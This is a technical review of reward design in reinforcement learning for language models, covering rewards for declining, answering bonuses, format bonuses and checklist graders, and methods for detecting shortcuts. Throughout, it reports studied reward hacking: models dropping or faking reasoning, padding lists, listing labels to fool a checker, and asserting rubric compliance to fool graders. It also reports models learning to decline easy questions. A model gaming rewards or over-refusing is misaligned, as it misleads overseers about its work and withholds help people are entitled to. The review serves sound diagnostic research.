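Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO to answer factual questions using retrieved documents. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one −1, and they varied the reward for declining. The table expresses each negative reward as the equivalent answering bonus:

| Reward for declining | Equivalent answering bonus | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
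|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 | 1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | – | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Compared with a neutral reward for declining, the equivalent of a 0.5 bonus for answering led to 1.1 percentage points more right answers and 7.5 points more wrong ones. Only about one in eight of the extra answers was right, although the scoring rule made answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right was at least 25%. The model trained with the bonus even earned slightly less under its own scoring rule than the model trained with the neutral reward would have, 0.231 per question against 0.252. With one result for each setting, this small difference may be chance, but the bonus clearly added few right answers here.

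A model's ability matters as much as the reward. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two models on medical multiple-choice questions, again giving 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Before training, when the models were allowed to decline, 48% of the answers Granite-3.3-2B gave were right, compared with 71% for Qwen-3-4B.

| Reward for declining | Threshold | Granite: right | Wrong | Declined | Qwen: right | Wrong | Declined |
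|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41% |

Each question has four options, so a random guess is right 25% of the time and earns the same on average as declining when the reward for declining is −0.5. Neither model declined at all under that reward. With a reward of 0.3 instead, Qwen's right answers fell by about 13 percentage points and its wrong answers by 29, but Granite stopped answering altogether. The test set had only about 100 questions, so a gap of a few points means little.

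Changing the reward has no effect if the model never declines in the first place. On open-ended mathematics, Granite declined only 0.03% of the time before training and never afterwards, so there were almost no abstentions to reinforce. Jha and colleagues then fine-tuned it on data in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". After further reinforcement learning, it got 35% right and 26% wrong and declined the other 39%. They present this as halving the original error rate for a loss of about ten points in accuracy. But the model trained without this warm-up got 66% right and 34% wrong, so compared with that model, the warm-up avoided 8 points of wrong answers and lost 31 points of right ones. (The two runs also used somewhat different rewards for declining.)

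The best results come from Mohamadi and colleagues, who left the reward for declining at 0 and varied the penalty for a wrong answer. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on the harder problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics:

| Penalty | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

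A penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors and reduced right answers by one point. Raising it to 10 cut errors by another 3.5 points but reduced right answers by almost 25 points, which would be worthwhile only where mistakes are very harmful. The training checkpoint was chosen on the same problems used for the reported results, so the figures may be slightly too favorable.

A reward can also favour declining much more strongly than these do without producing a model that always declines. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for either a right answer or an expression of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. Answering therefore never earns more than declining, which puts the threshold at 100%. The trained Qwen3-8B still declined only 55.2% of questions on PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, and 27.5% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Of the questions it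 answered, it got 40.2% right on PopQA, up from 22.3% before training, and 60.9% right on GPQA, up from 49.4%. The threshold indicates which behaviour the reward favours, but it doesn't predict how often a model will decline after a finite training run.

### When a model declines too often

The threshold formula treats each question separately, but training changes parameters that affect every question. A penalty meant to discourage bad guesses on hard questions can therefore also make the model decline easy questions it would have answered correctly.

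Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested this on grade-school mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was right in 70% of its answers to the training problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and a penalty for a wrong answer. At 70% accuracy, answering everything breaks even when the penalty is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. They trained with penalties on both sides of this value:

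| Penalty | Threshold | Held-out problems declined after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.9 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.9 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.4 | 90% | at least 99% (two runs) |

At the highest penalty, the model declined even the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. At the lower penalties, it kept answering most of the problems where its chance of success was below the threshold. It behaved as though its average accuracy determined whether to answer. A penalty of 2.9 should have favoured declining at first, but the model's accuracy rose above 75% within 40 steps, and it kept answering.

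The medical results fit this explanation. Granite started at 48% accuracy, just below the 50% threshold that applies when declining earns 0, and ended up declining 78% of questions. Qwen started well above that threshold and ended up declining 16%. Average accuracy below the threshold is a warning sign that a model may decline too often, but it doesn't reliably predict this. Mohamadi and colleagues' MATH model kept answering about two thirds of the problems under a 91% threshold, even though the model trained without a penalty was right only 88.6% of the time. On logic puzzles with a penalty of 10, their smaller model declined 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80 but only 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, it declined everything.

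Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, isolated one reason a model learns to decline questions it can answer. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard factual questions for which answering everything lost reward on average. The model chose between answering and refusing with its first token, so they could directly measure the probability that it would answer. On a set of easy questions, the median probability fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten steps. When they forced the model to answer those questions, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

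They then repeated the training without the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000 in all three runs. The penalties for wrong answers to hard questions had taught the model to refuse easy ones. A KL penalty, which penalizes drifting away from the original model, did not prevent this because its corrective effect also fades as the probability of answering approaches zero. A 7-billion-parameter model refused nearly everything for about 6,000 steps before it recovered.

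Che and colleagues recommend making the model answer every question during training and report its confidence, and applying the threshold only when people use it. If *r* is the reported confidence and *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

2*Y* + 1 − (*Y* − *r*)²

The last term rewards accurate confidence. With that term alone, a model with a 30% chance of being right could get a higher reward by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting 0% confidence. The 2*Y* term removes that incentive. With this reward, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions it would answer at the chosen threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. Che and colleagues read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the result may not apply to confidence stated in words. Mohamadi and colleagues compared their own method with a model that stated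 its confidence, and found that training the model to decline directly gave better results whenever wrong answers carried a penalty.

A poor checker can also make a model decline too often. If a checker marks only 70% of right answers as correct, a reward meant to favour answering above a 50% chance of being right will favour it only above 71%. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model grader with a simple rule-based one, the trained model declined about 96% of questions and got almost none right.

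Supervised fine-tuning can have the same result. Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to say "I don't know" to every training question it had failed in 256 attempts. In a test on grade-school mathematics, that model declined 91.3% of the problems, although the original model solved 83.0% of them.

### Hedged answers

A hedged answer can earn an answering bonus without risking the penalty for being wrong. Suppose a scorer counts "it depends on several factors" as an answer, pays *c* for it and doesn't mark it wrong. A definite answer earns *q*(1 + *k*) − *k* + *c* on average, so the hedged answer earns more when

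*q* < *k*/(1 + *k*)

The hedged answer also earns more than declining whenever *c* is greater than *u*. With *k* = 1, *c* = 0.2 and *u* = 0, the average rewards are:

| Response | 30% chance of being right | 45% chance | 60% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definite answer | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Hedged answer | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 45%, the bonus makes a definite answer better than declining, as the designer intended, but hedging is better still. A definite answer is the best choice only above 50%, the same threshold as without the bonus. Once a model can hedge safely, the bonus rewards vague answers without increasing the number of definite ones.

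This problem disappears if the penalty *k* is 0, because the threshold for hedging is then also 0 and a definite answer with any chance of being right gets a higher reward than hedging. It also disappears if the scorer treats a reply that commits to nothing as an abstention and gives it a reward of *u*.

The scorer shouldn't treat every imprecise answer this way. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date. The second is less precise but can still be checked, and it is more honest if the model can reliably give only the season. A scorer could give it partial credit if the season is right.

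None of these training studies both gave a bonus for vague replies and counted how often they appeared, so the hedging thresholds are inferred from the arithmetic. In the closest experiment, Bottman and Oblomkov asked models whether a Python function was correct. The answer "buggy" received a reward only if the model also supplied an input that made the function fail. The answer "correct" is not vague, but it was similarly safe because it always received 0.3, even when the function had a bug.

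They trained two models at several values of the reward for finding a bug. The first column below gives the average reward for trying to find one, based on the model's success rate before training, divided by the 0.3 for the safe answer:

| Average reward for trying, relative to the safe answer | Bugs reported: Qwen coder | Phi-3.5 | Correct programs accepted: Qwen coder | Phi-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
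| Before training | 66% | 65% | 80% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 49% | 97% | 94% |
| 2 | 74% | 66% | 79% | 78% |
| 3 | 93% | 87% | 45% | 52% |

When the safe answer earned slightly more reward, both models almost stopped reporting bugs. At a ratio of 1.25, reporting a bug earned more on average, but the two models' reporting rates first fell to 0% and 7% and had only partly recovered when training ended. Half of the programs were correct, and learning to answer "correct" for those led the models to give the same answer for buggy programs. Hedging might spread in the same way if a vague answer is appropriate for some prompts. At a ratio of 3, the models instead labeled about half of the correct programs as buggy. Most of these figures come from single runs.

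### Listing several candidates

A model can also avoid committing by listing several possible answers. Suppose it gives three candidates chances of 40%, 30% and 20%, and a correct answer scores 1 while a wrong one scores −1. Giving only the most likely candidate scores an average of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. If the scorer accepts any response that contains the right answer, listing all three scores an average of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The loosest parser in the small 2026 arithmetic experiment had this weakness.

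Dividing the credit by the number of candidates still favors the list, which would earn 0.9/3 − 0.1 = 0.2, more than the best single answer, because it usually avoids the penalty. A safer rule scores each candidate as if it were the only one and averages the results. Under this rule, the list earns −0.4, and no list can earn more on average than its best candidate alone. The simplest rule is to treat any list as wrong unless the question asks for one.

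Some indirect evidence suggests that models learn to exploit lenient scoring of lists. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model had to cite the reasons for a decision, and an exact checker could determine whether each reason mattered. When a more lenient checker supplied the training reward, the model padded its list with irrelevant reasons. The overall F1 score did not reveal the padding. In every replication of one such experiment, the model scored lower under the exact checker than a model trained with that checker, and the difference was significant in most replications. The lists contained reasons rather than alternative answers, so the study supports the general concern but doesn't test the arithmetic above.

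### When an answering bonus makes sense

An answering bonus is most useful for a model that declines questions it could answer, but it has to take effect before the model stops answering altogether. If all the rollouts in a group decline, they all earn *u*, so GRPO makes no update, however large the bonus is.

Even an occasional answer doesn't restore the bonus to its intended size. Suppose one of eight rollouts answers and the other seven decline, with *k* = 3, *c* = 0.5 and *u* = 0. A right answer earns 1.5 and a wrong one earns −2.5, but their advantages are +2.65 and −2.65. Training therefore favours answering when the model is right more than half the time, although the designer set the threshold at 62.5%. Che and colleagues proved that the size of the penalty cancels out in such groups and the threshold becomes 50%. The bonus cancels out too, unless it is large enough to make even a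 wrong answer earn more than declining. Subtracting the average reward without dividing by the standard deviation keeps the bonus and penalty at their intended size.

If wrong answers have no penalty, a bonus for answering acts like a format bonus in a group with no correct answers. When some rollouts guess wrongly and the rest decline, even a tiny bonus reinforces guessing as strongly as a large one would.

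A guess can still be useful when it is easy to check, as when a programmer can test a suggested bug fix in seconds. A wrong answer then does little harm, so the designer can lower the penalty *k* instead of adding a bonus. With *c* and *u* at 0, a penalty of 2/3 gives the same 40% threshold as a penalty of 1 with a bonus of 0.2. The lower penalty doesn't give hedging a higher reward than declining.

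Declining is more valuable when another system can take over the question. Mohamadi and colleagues passed each question to their most cautious model first, then to less cautious ones until one answered. This reached 90.0% accuracy on MATH with an average of 1.58 queries per problem. An answering bonus would undermine this system by encouraging the cautious models to answer questions they should hand over. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) extends the idea by letting a model abandon its reasoning at any point and receive a reward that represents the value of handing the question over.

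A temporary bonus may be safer than a permanent one. In a separate experiment on logic problems, Bottman and Oblomkov first trained a model with a reward that strongly favoured real attempts, then reduced that advantage once the model had improved. By the end, 78% to 82% of its verdicts were honest on problems where the safe answer was wrong, compared with 20% to 47% for models trained with the smaller advantage from the start. A similar schedule for factual questions would start with an answering bonus or a low penalty for mistakes, and make the reward stricter as accuracy improved. Bottman and Oblomkov did not test such a schedule with models that could say "I don't know".

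## Checking a trained model for behaviour the bonus produced

A model can finish training with a high reward and near-perfect format after learning very little. Some models earn reward without doing the intended work, as with hedged answers, Verma's search agent and the stub programs that Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues found. A developer who looks only at the total reward can miss several other failures just as easily.

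### Reasoning that disappears

In *Policy Optimization Prefers the Path of Least Resistance*, Sanyal, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a format bonus treats the think block as optional. They trained six models from five families, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and logic. One version of the format reward accepted only a think block followed by an answer block. The other also accepted alternating blocks, or an answer block alone. In every run with the second version, the model ended up writing only an answer block.

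These are the average accuracies of the six models:

| Task | Think block required | Think block optional | Largest loss for one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 86.7% | 82.8% | 8.2 points |
| Programming | 68.6% | 65.8% | 4.9 points |
| Logical reading | 77.8% | 73.1% | 6.3 points |
| Planning puzzles | 73.3% | 70.3% | 4.7 points |

Accuracy was lower with the optional block in 21 of the 24 comparisons, and the average drop across all 24 was 3.6 points. The reward may not account for the whole drop, because the prompts also differed. One told the model to think first, while the other let it think whenever it felt this was appropriate.

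An answer block alone earned the same format reward as the longer form, so skipping the think block didn't directly increase the reward. It could have done so indirectly, because a simpler format is harder to get wrong. A right answer earned 8 more than a wrong one, and a well-formed response earned 7 more than a malformed one. If the accuracy and format rewards had equal weight, losing 3.6 percentage points of accuracy lowered the average reward by 0.29 per response. A drop of just over 4 percentage points in the rate of malformed responses would offset this. Sanyal and colleagues don't report that rate, so this is only a possible explanation.

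Counting missing think tags also overstates how much reasoning was lost. Sanyal and colleagues print three sample responses, all with wrong answers. In two of them, the model had moved its working into the answer block. In the third, it wrote only "10", and the right answer was 13. A developer who counts missing think blocks should therefore also measure how much working appears anywhere in the response.

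Sanyal and colleagues say in their summary that the collapse persists even when the full format earns up to four times as much, but their detailed results don't support this. In that experiment, a boxed answer earned 1, a boxed answer inside answer tags earned 2 more, and the full format earned another 4. The models learned the box first, made little progress on the other two formats for 150 to 200 steps, and then learned both together. In a separate experiment, three formats earned equal amounts and a response could match only one of them. Every run settled on the easiest, which is unsurprising when the harder formats earn nothing extra. There is good evidence that models drop the think block when a simpler format earns as much, but only weak evidence that they do so when it earns much less.

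The change can come late and suddenly. In one run with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the reward jumped and the responses became much shorter around step 600. A developer who checked the model at step 500 would have seen no sign of it. The GRPO runs in this study didn't divide by the standard deviation, so this failure doesn't depend on the cancellation that makes a small bonus act like a large one.

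### Filler inside the tags

A rule that requires a think block doesn't guarantee any thinking inside it. Xie and colleagues list seven things their model did under early versions of their format rule for logic puzzles. The right-hand column suggests a way to find each one:

| What the model did | How to find it |
|---|---|
| Skipped the think block and answered directly | Count responses without a think block |
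| Put its reasoning inside the answer block | Measure the length of each block |
| Guessed repeatedly without proper reasoning | Count the candidate answers in each response |
| Added irrelevant nonsense to the answer | Read samples |
| Arranged a correct answer so that the checker couldn't extract it | Compare a strict parser with a lenient one |
| Went back to thinking after giving an answer | Check the number and order of the tags |
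| Repeated the question, or wrote a phrase like "thinking process here" | Measure how much of the think block copies the prompt |

The last item probably comes from the prompt, which showed the model a template with the words "reasoning process here" between the think tags. The model could therefore fill the block by copying the prompt almost word for word. A prompt that describes the format without sample text would remove this shortcut.

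Some of these behaviours are more worrying than others. An answer that the checker can't extract loses reward, so it is a formatting mistake rather than a way to exploit the bonus. Reasoning in the wrong block may still be good reasoning. Xie and colleagues give no frequencies, so we can't tell which of the seven behaviours were common or whether training made them more common.

They responded by requiring each tag to appear exactly once and in the right order, with genuine reasoning in the think block and a readable conclusion. They call the result "nearly unhackable" but don't explain how a rule-based check recognised genuine reasoning, the hardest of these requirements to automate.

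### One format for every task

A model may also learn one format so thoroughly that it uses it where the prompt asks for another. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAR*, trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of mathematics, programming, translation and conversation, using several sources of reward. The instructions asked for four hash signs before the answer to problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and for a box around the answer to harder competition problems. Three of the rewards came from learned reward models:

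| Reward | GSM8K | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.0% | 19.8% |
| Learned model, SkyLlama | 0% | 35.8% |
| Learned model, SeedX | 0% | 72.6% |
| Learned model, SkyQwen | 0% | 67.0% |
| Exact match of the final number, for mathematics | 95.3% | 53.8% |

Feng and colleagues read the responses and found that the three models with a score of 0 had used the box for both kinds of problem. A model that solves 72.6% of the competition problems can almost certainly still solve some of the 1,319 easier ones. A score of exactly zero also suggests a problem with the answer format, because a model that had only become worse at arithmetic would still get some answers right.

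Feng and colleagues didn't rescore the responses with a parser that accepted either marker, so the true accuracy is unknown. The untrained model may also have lost points for using the wrong marker, so the rise from 32.0% to 95.3% may overstate the improvement in accuracy.

This failure has been called format hacking, but none of the three rewards had an explicit format term, and the results don't show that the box earned extra reward. The learned reward models may have been indifferent to the marker, which would have let the policy drift into the habit of using it. A bonus that always rewards the same marker could strengthen that habit, so a developer who uses one should test the trained model on prompts that ask for a different format.

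### Credit from checklist graders

No program can check an open-ended answer such as medical advice, so developers often have a language model grade it against a checklist, or rubric, and add up the points. Each item can cause the same trouble as a format bonus, because it may be easier to satisfy than the whole task.

A grader may give credit for content that is absent from the response. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asked how often to have checkups after a stent operation and whether the schedule varied by region. The checklist required the model to ask where the patient lived. The response only mentioned that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader marked the item as satisfied.

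Fan and Yoon measured this problem by editing 1,000 responses that a grader had judged correct during training. In one version they deleted everything the checklist item required and left the generic statements. In the other they deleted generic statements and kept the required content. They then counted how many of the original awards survived:

| Grader | Required content deleted | Generic statements deleted |
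|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B with two graders on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. The training reward rose while scores from a panel of three stronger models fell. Deleting the content that was supposed to earn credit removed only 18% of one grader's awards and 30% of the other's. Another language model made the deletions and may sometimes have left a trace of the required content, but it would have had to do so very often to explain why so many awards remained.

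Claims of compliance can earn credit too. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, prepared models for reinforcement learning on science questions in two ways. One model first learned to imitate answers from a teacher that had seen the checklist and had instructions to maximise the score. The other received the teacher's feedback on its own responses, token by token. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues searched the responses for references to the checklist and for statements about their own correctness, structure or length. They then had the same grader score the flagged responses again, with an instruction to give no credit for such claims alone:

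| Preparation | Responses flagged | Original score | Score after regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the teacher's answers | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| Feedback on the model's own responses | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |

One response from the first model described a derivation without giving it, and included claims that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria. The grader gave it full marks. The second model's answer to the same question contained actual formulas and scored 0.648.

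Wang and colleagues suspect that the teacher's answers contained claims of this kind, that the model learned to make them by imitating the teacher, and that reinforcement learning then amplified them. In another run, they removed the instruction to maximise the score, and the model learned to write outlines of answers, which earned credit without the required content. A keyword search finds only the phrases a developer already suspects, so it would probably have missed the outlines.

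A grader that judges each checklist item correctly can still reward the wrong answer if it just adds up the items. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compares a reminder to stay hydrated with a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care. If both items count equally, a model can gain more by adding easy reminders than by improving the decision. After training with this kind of reward, Qwen3-4B's checklist score on medical questions rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

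The trained model's answers were about four times as long as before. It answered "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the referral should not be buried in text. Cutting the answers by 42% left the physician-criteria score about the same, so length was not the main cause of the failures.

The damage also depended on the subject. Of two graders who saw no checklist, one preferred the untrained model's medical answers in 65.7% of comparisons and the other in 93.6%. In creative and practical writing, both almost always preferred the trained model.

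### Checking the reward before training

Some of these problems are visible before training starts. The medical study edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and measured how the checklist reward changed. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A harmless paraphrase changed the reward by about one point, so the deletion had no clear effect.

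A developer can test a format bonus by writing a few bad responses by hand and scoring them with the reward function. These should include an empty think block, a copy of the question, a stub answer, a vague answer and a correct answer with the wrong marker. If the empty block earns the whole bonus, reading the reward function will usually reveal why. This test shows which shortcuts would earn the bonus, but not whether the model will learn them.

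### Logging each reward term

During training, the developer should record the outcome reward, the format bonus and any other term separately, before applying their weights. Suppose the format bonus has a weight *w* of 0.2, and compliance rises from 40% to 100% while accuracy falls from 30% to 22%. The average total reward still rises from 0.38 to 0.42, so a graph of the total alone would show improvement.

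Format is usually easier to learn than the task, so a format term that rises alone early in training isn't necessarily a problem. In Sanyal and colleagues' runs, the easiest format term levelled off after 200 to 300 steps. If the outcome reward is still flat or falling well after that, the bonus may be the cause. Harder training prompts could have the same effect, so the developer should first rule them out by measuring accuracy on a fixed set of prompts throughout the run.

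The same log should also include the length of the whole response and of the think block. In Sanyal and colleagues' run, the pattern from step 600 was a sudden fall in length together with a jump in reward. Responses can also get shorter because the model has stopped repeating itself, in which case accuracy should hold steady.

### Tracking all-wrong groups

The next quantities to track are the share of groups in which every response is wrong, and how many of these all-wrong groups contain both formatted and unformatted responses. In those mixed groups, even a tiny bonus can determine the whole update. The warning sign is that format compliance approaches 100% within all-wrong groups while the share of such groups stays level or grows.

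Hard problems are a good place to look for shortcuts, which are fairly common there. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzles in which they had to find a rule, such as "trains with a red car go east". Some models listed the eastbound trains by name instead, which satisfied a checker that only compared labels. Of the 498 shortcuts the researchers found, 458 were in the harder half of the puzzles.

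A high share of all-wrong groups can have causes unrelated to the bonus. If a model solves every prompt 5% of the time, 66% of groups of eight will contain no success. If it solves half the prompts 10% of the time and the rest never, its average success rate is still 5%, but 72% of groups will contain no success. The developer should therefore compare the share with its earlier value on the same prompts, not with a share calculated from the average success rate. A parser that rejects correct answers also makes groups look all-wrong, so the developer should recheck a sample of these groups with a more lenient parser.

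### Comparing a strict and a lenient parser

After training, the developer scores the same held-out responses with a strict parser and a lenient one. Doing this for the model before and after training gives one of these patterns:

| Change in strict score | Change in lenient score | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | The model improved at the task, perhaps along with its formatting |
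| Up | Flat | The model learned where to put answers it could already find |
| Up | Down | The formatting improved at the expense of the task |
| Down, perhaps to zero | Flat or up | The model uses another marker, or the parser is faulty |
| Down | Down | The model lost skill, or its responses now run into the token limit |

Feng and colleagues' results look like the fourth pattern, although they ran only the strict test. If a correct hand-written answer gets full marks from the parser, the fault is in the model's output.

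The lenient parser can also be misleading, so the developer should read the responses where the two parsers disagree. Small changes in score may also be noise, since the standard error is about 2.2 points with 500 problems and an accuracy near 50%.

A developer can also test whether the model has learned only one format. The developer asks for the answer in a way that training never rewarded, such as on a last line without tags, and compares the trained model with the untrained one. If only the trained model ignores the request, training has narrowed the range of formats it will use.

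### Reading samples

Automatic counts miss any behaviour that nobody thought to count, but reading responses can reveal it. A random sample of 100 responses has a 95% chance of including at least one example of any behaviour that occurs in 3% of responses. Reading responses that are more likely to show a problem also helps, such as the wrong answers with the highest rewards, the shortest think blocks and the responses from all-wrong groups.

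The signs of behaviour produced by the bonus are those in Xie and colleagues' list, along with stubs, repeated text and statements about how good the response is. An almost empty think block is harmless on a problem that needs no working. The block may also look empty because a chat template deleted the reasoning, so the developer should read the model's raw output.

With a checklist grader, the developer can repeat Fan and Yoon's deletion test on a few dozen responses. If a score stays the same after the required content is removed, that suggests the grader is faulty. The test's control matters because a grader whose scores change after any edit would also withdraw some awards when that content is removed.

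### Retraining without the bonus

The checks so far can show that a model behaves badly, but not that the bonus caused it. To test the cause, the developer has to train again from the same starting model, with the same data and settings, changing only the bonus. Its weight should be set to zero, because lowering it may change nothing in groups where every answer is wrong.

Helff and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on their train puzzles. They trained two copies of one model, changing only the checker. The first checker compared labels, so a list of names could pass. The second renamed all the trains before testing the rule, which makes a list of names fail but doesn't affect a real rule. They then scored each model with both checkers. For the model trained with the first checker, a gap between the two scores appeared partway through training and kept widening, while the gap for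 the other model stayed near zero.

If the unwanted behaviour disappears when the model is trained without the bonus, the bonus is the likely cause. If it remains, a length penalty, a strict parser or the starting model may be responsible. In either case, the main alternative explanation is chance, since two runs with identical settings can differ by several points. When a run broke down, Loye and colleagues repeated it with two more random seeds, and reported a failure only if all three runs broke down. Three runs with the bonus and three without would be a reasonable minimum.

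The runs also have to be long enough. A comparison that stopped after 100 steps would have missed the change that Sanyal and colleagues saw at step 600. Long runs take less compute with a smaller model, but it may not find the same shortcuts as the larger one.

A model trained without the bonus may turn out worse. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization*, trained models to solve mathematics problems while reasoning in several languages. Without the format reward, the models often skipped reasoning steps, added irrelevant text or repeated themselves, especially in languages with less training data, such as Thai and Swahili. These problems were worst in the smallest model, which had 1.5 billion parameters. The format reward prevented some of the behaviour that a developer might blame on it.

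### Repairs and their limits

Wu and colleagues gave the format reward only to responses with at least 100 characters in the thinking section, because they wanted to stop the model from writing a few words and then the answer. Text without any reasoning can easily meet this minimum. For example, "Okay, let me think about this problem step by step. I will read the question carefully and then answer." has 103 characters. The rule is also uneven across languages, since 100 Chinese characters hold far more content than 100 letters of English. In their comparison, Wu and colleagues removed the whole format reward, so the separate effect of the length rule is unknown.

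Loye and colleagues instead used a penalty, their 0.6 deduction for empty final reasoning, to stop the agent from leaving out its reasoning as a shortcut to satisfying the safety rules. The deduction equals the reward for meeting an extra 30% of the criteria by weight, which is a strong incentive to write something, but a single word is enough to avoid it. The penalty also cancels out if every rollout in a group leaves out the reasoning, so it can discourage the first empty responses but can't bring reasoning back once it has vanished completely. Loye and colleagues report no run without the penalty.

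A stronger KL penalty might prevent all these shortcuts. When Sanyal and colleagues tripled it, the model didn't collapse to short answers, but its reward also stayed lower. In the medical study, a stronger penalty restored the quality of the answers only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning.

The most direct way to fix a checklist grader is to require evidence. Wang and colleagues had a separate grader quote the text that satisfied each content item, and checked that the quotation was in the response. They used this grader for evaluation and didn't test it as a training reward. Fan and Yoon changed the training reward. Their grader separately scores whether the response satisfies an item, contains the required content and supports it, and only the lowest of the three scores counts. Accuracy on PubMedQA, a test based on medical research papers, was 6.0 to 20.4 points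 higher than with an ordinary grader. Their method also revised the checklist during training and added a reward for including specific facts, so the stricter scoring may account for only part of the gain.

To address the problem of easily earned points, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes grouping related items so that a group earns credit only if the response satisfies all of them and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. Grouping raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8 without lowering its checklist score. The untrained model had scored 54.1, so most of the loss remained. Points still add up across groups, so a model can make up for failing one group by satisfying another.
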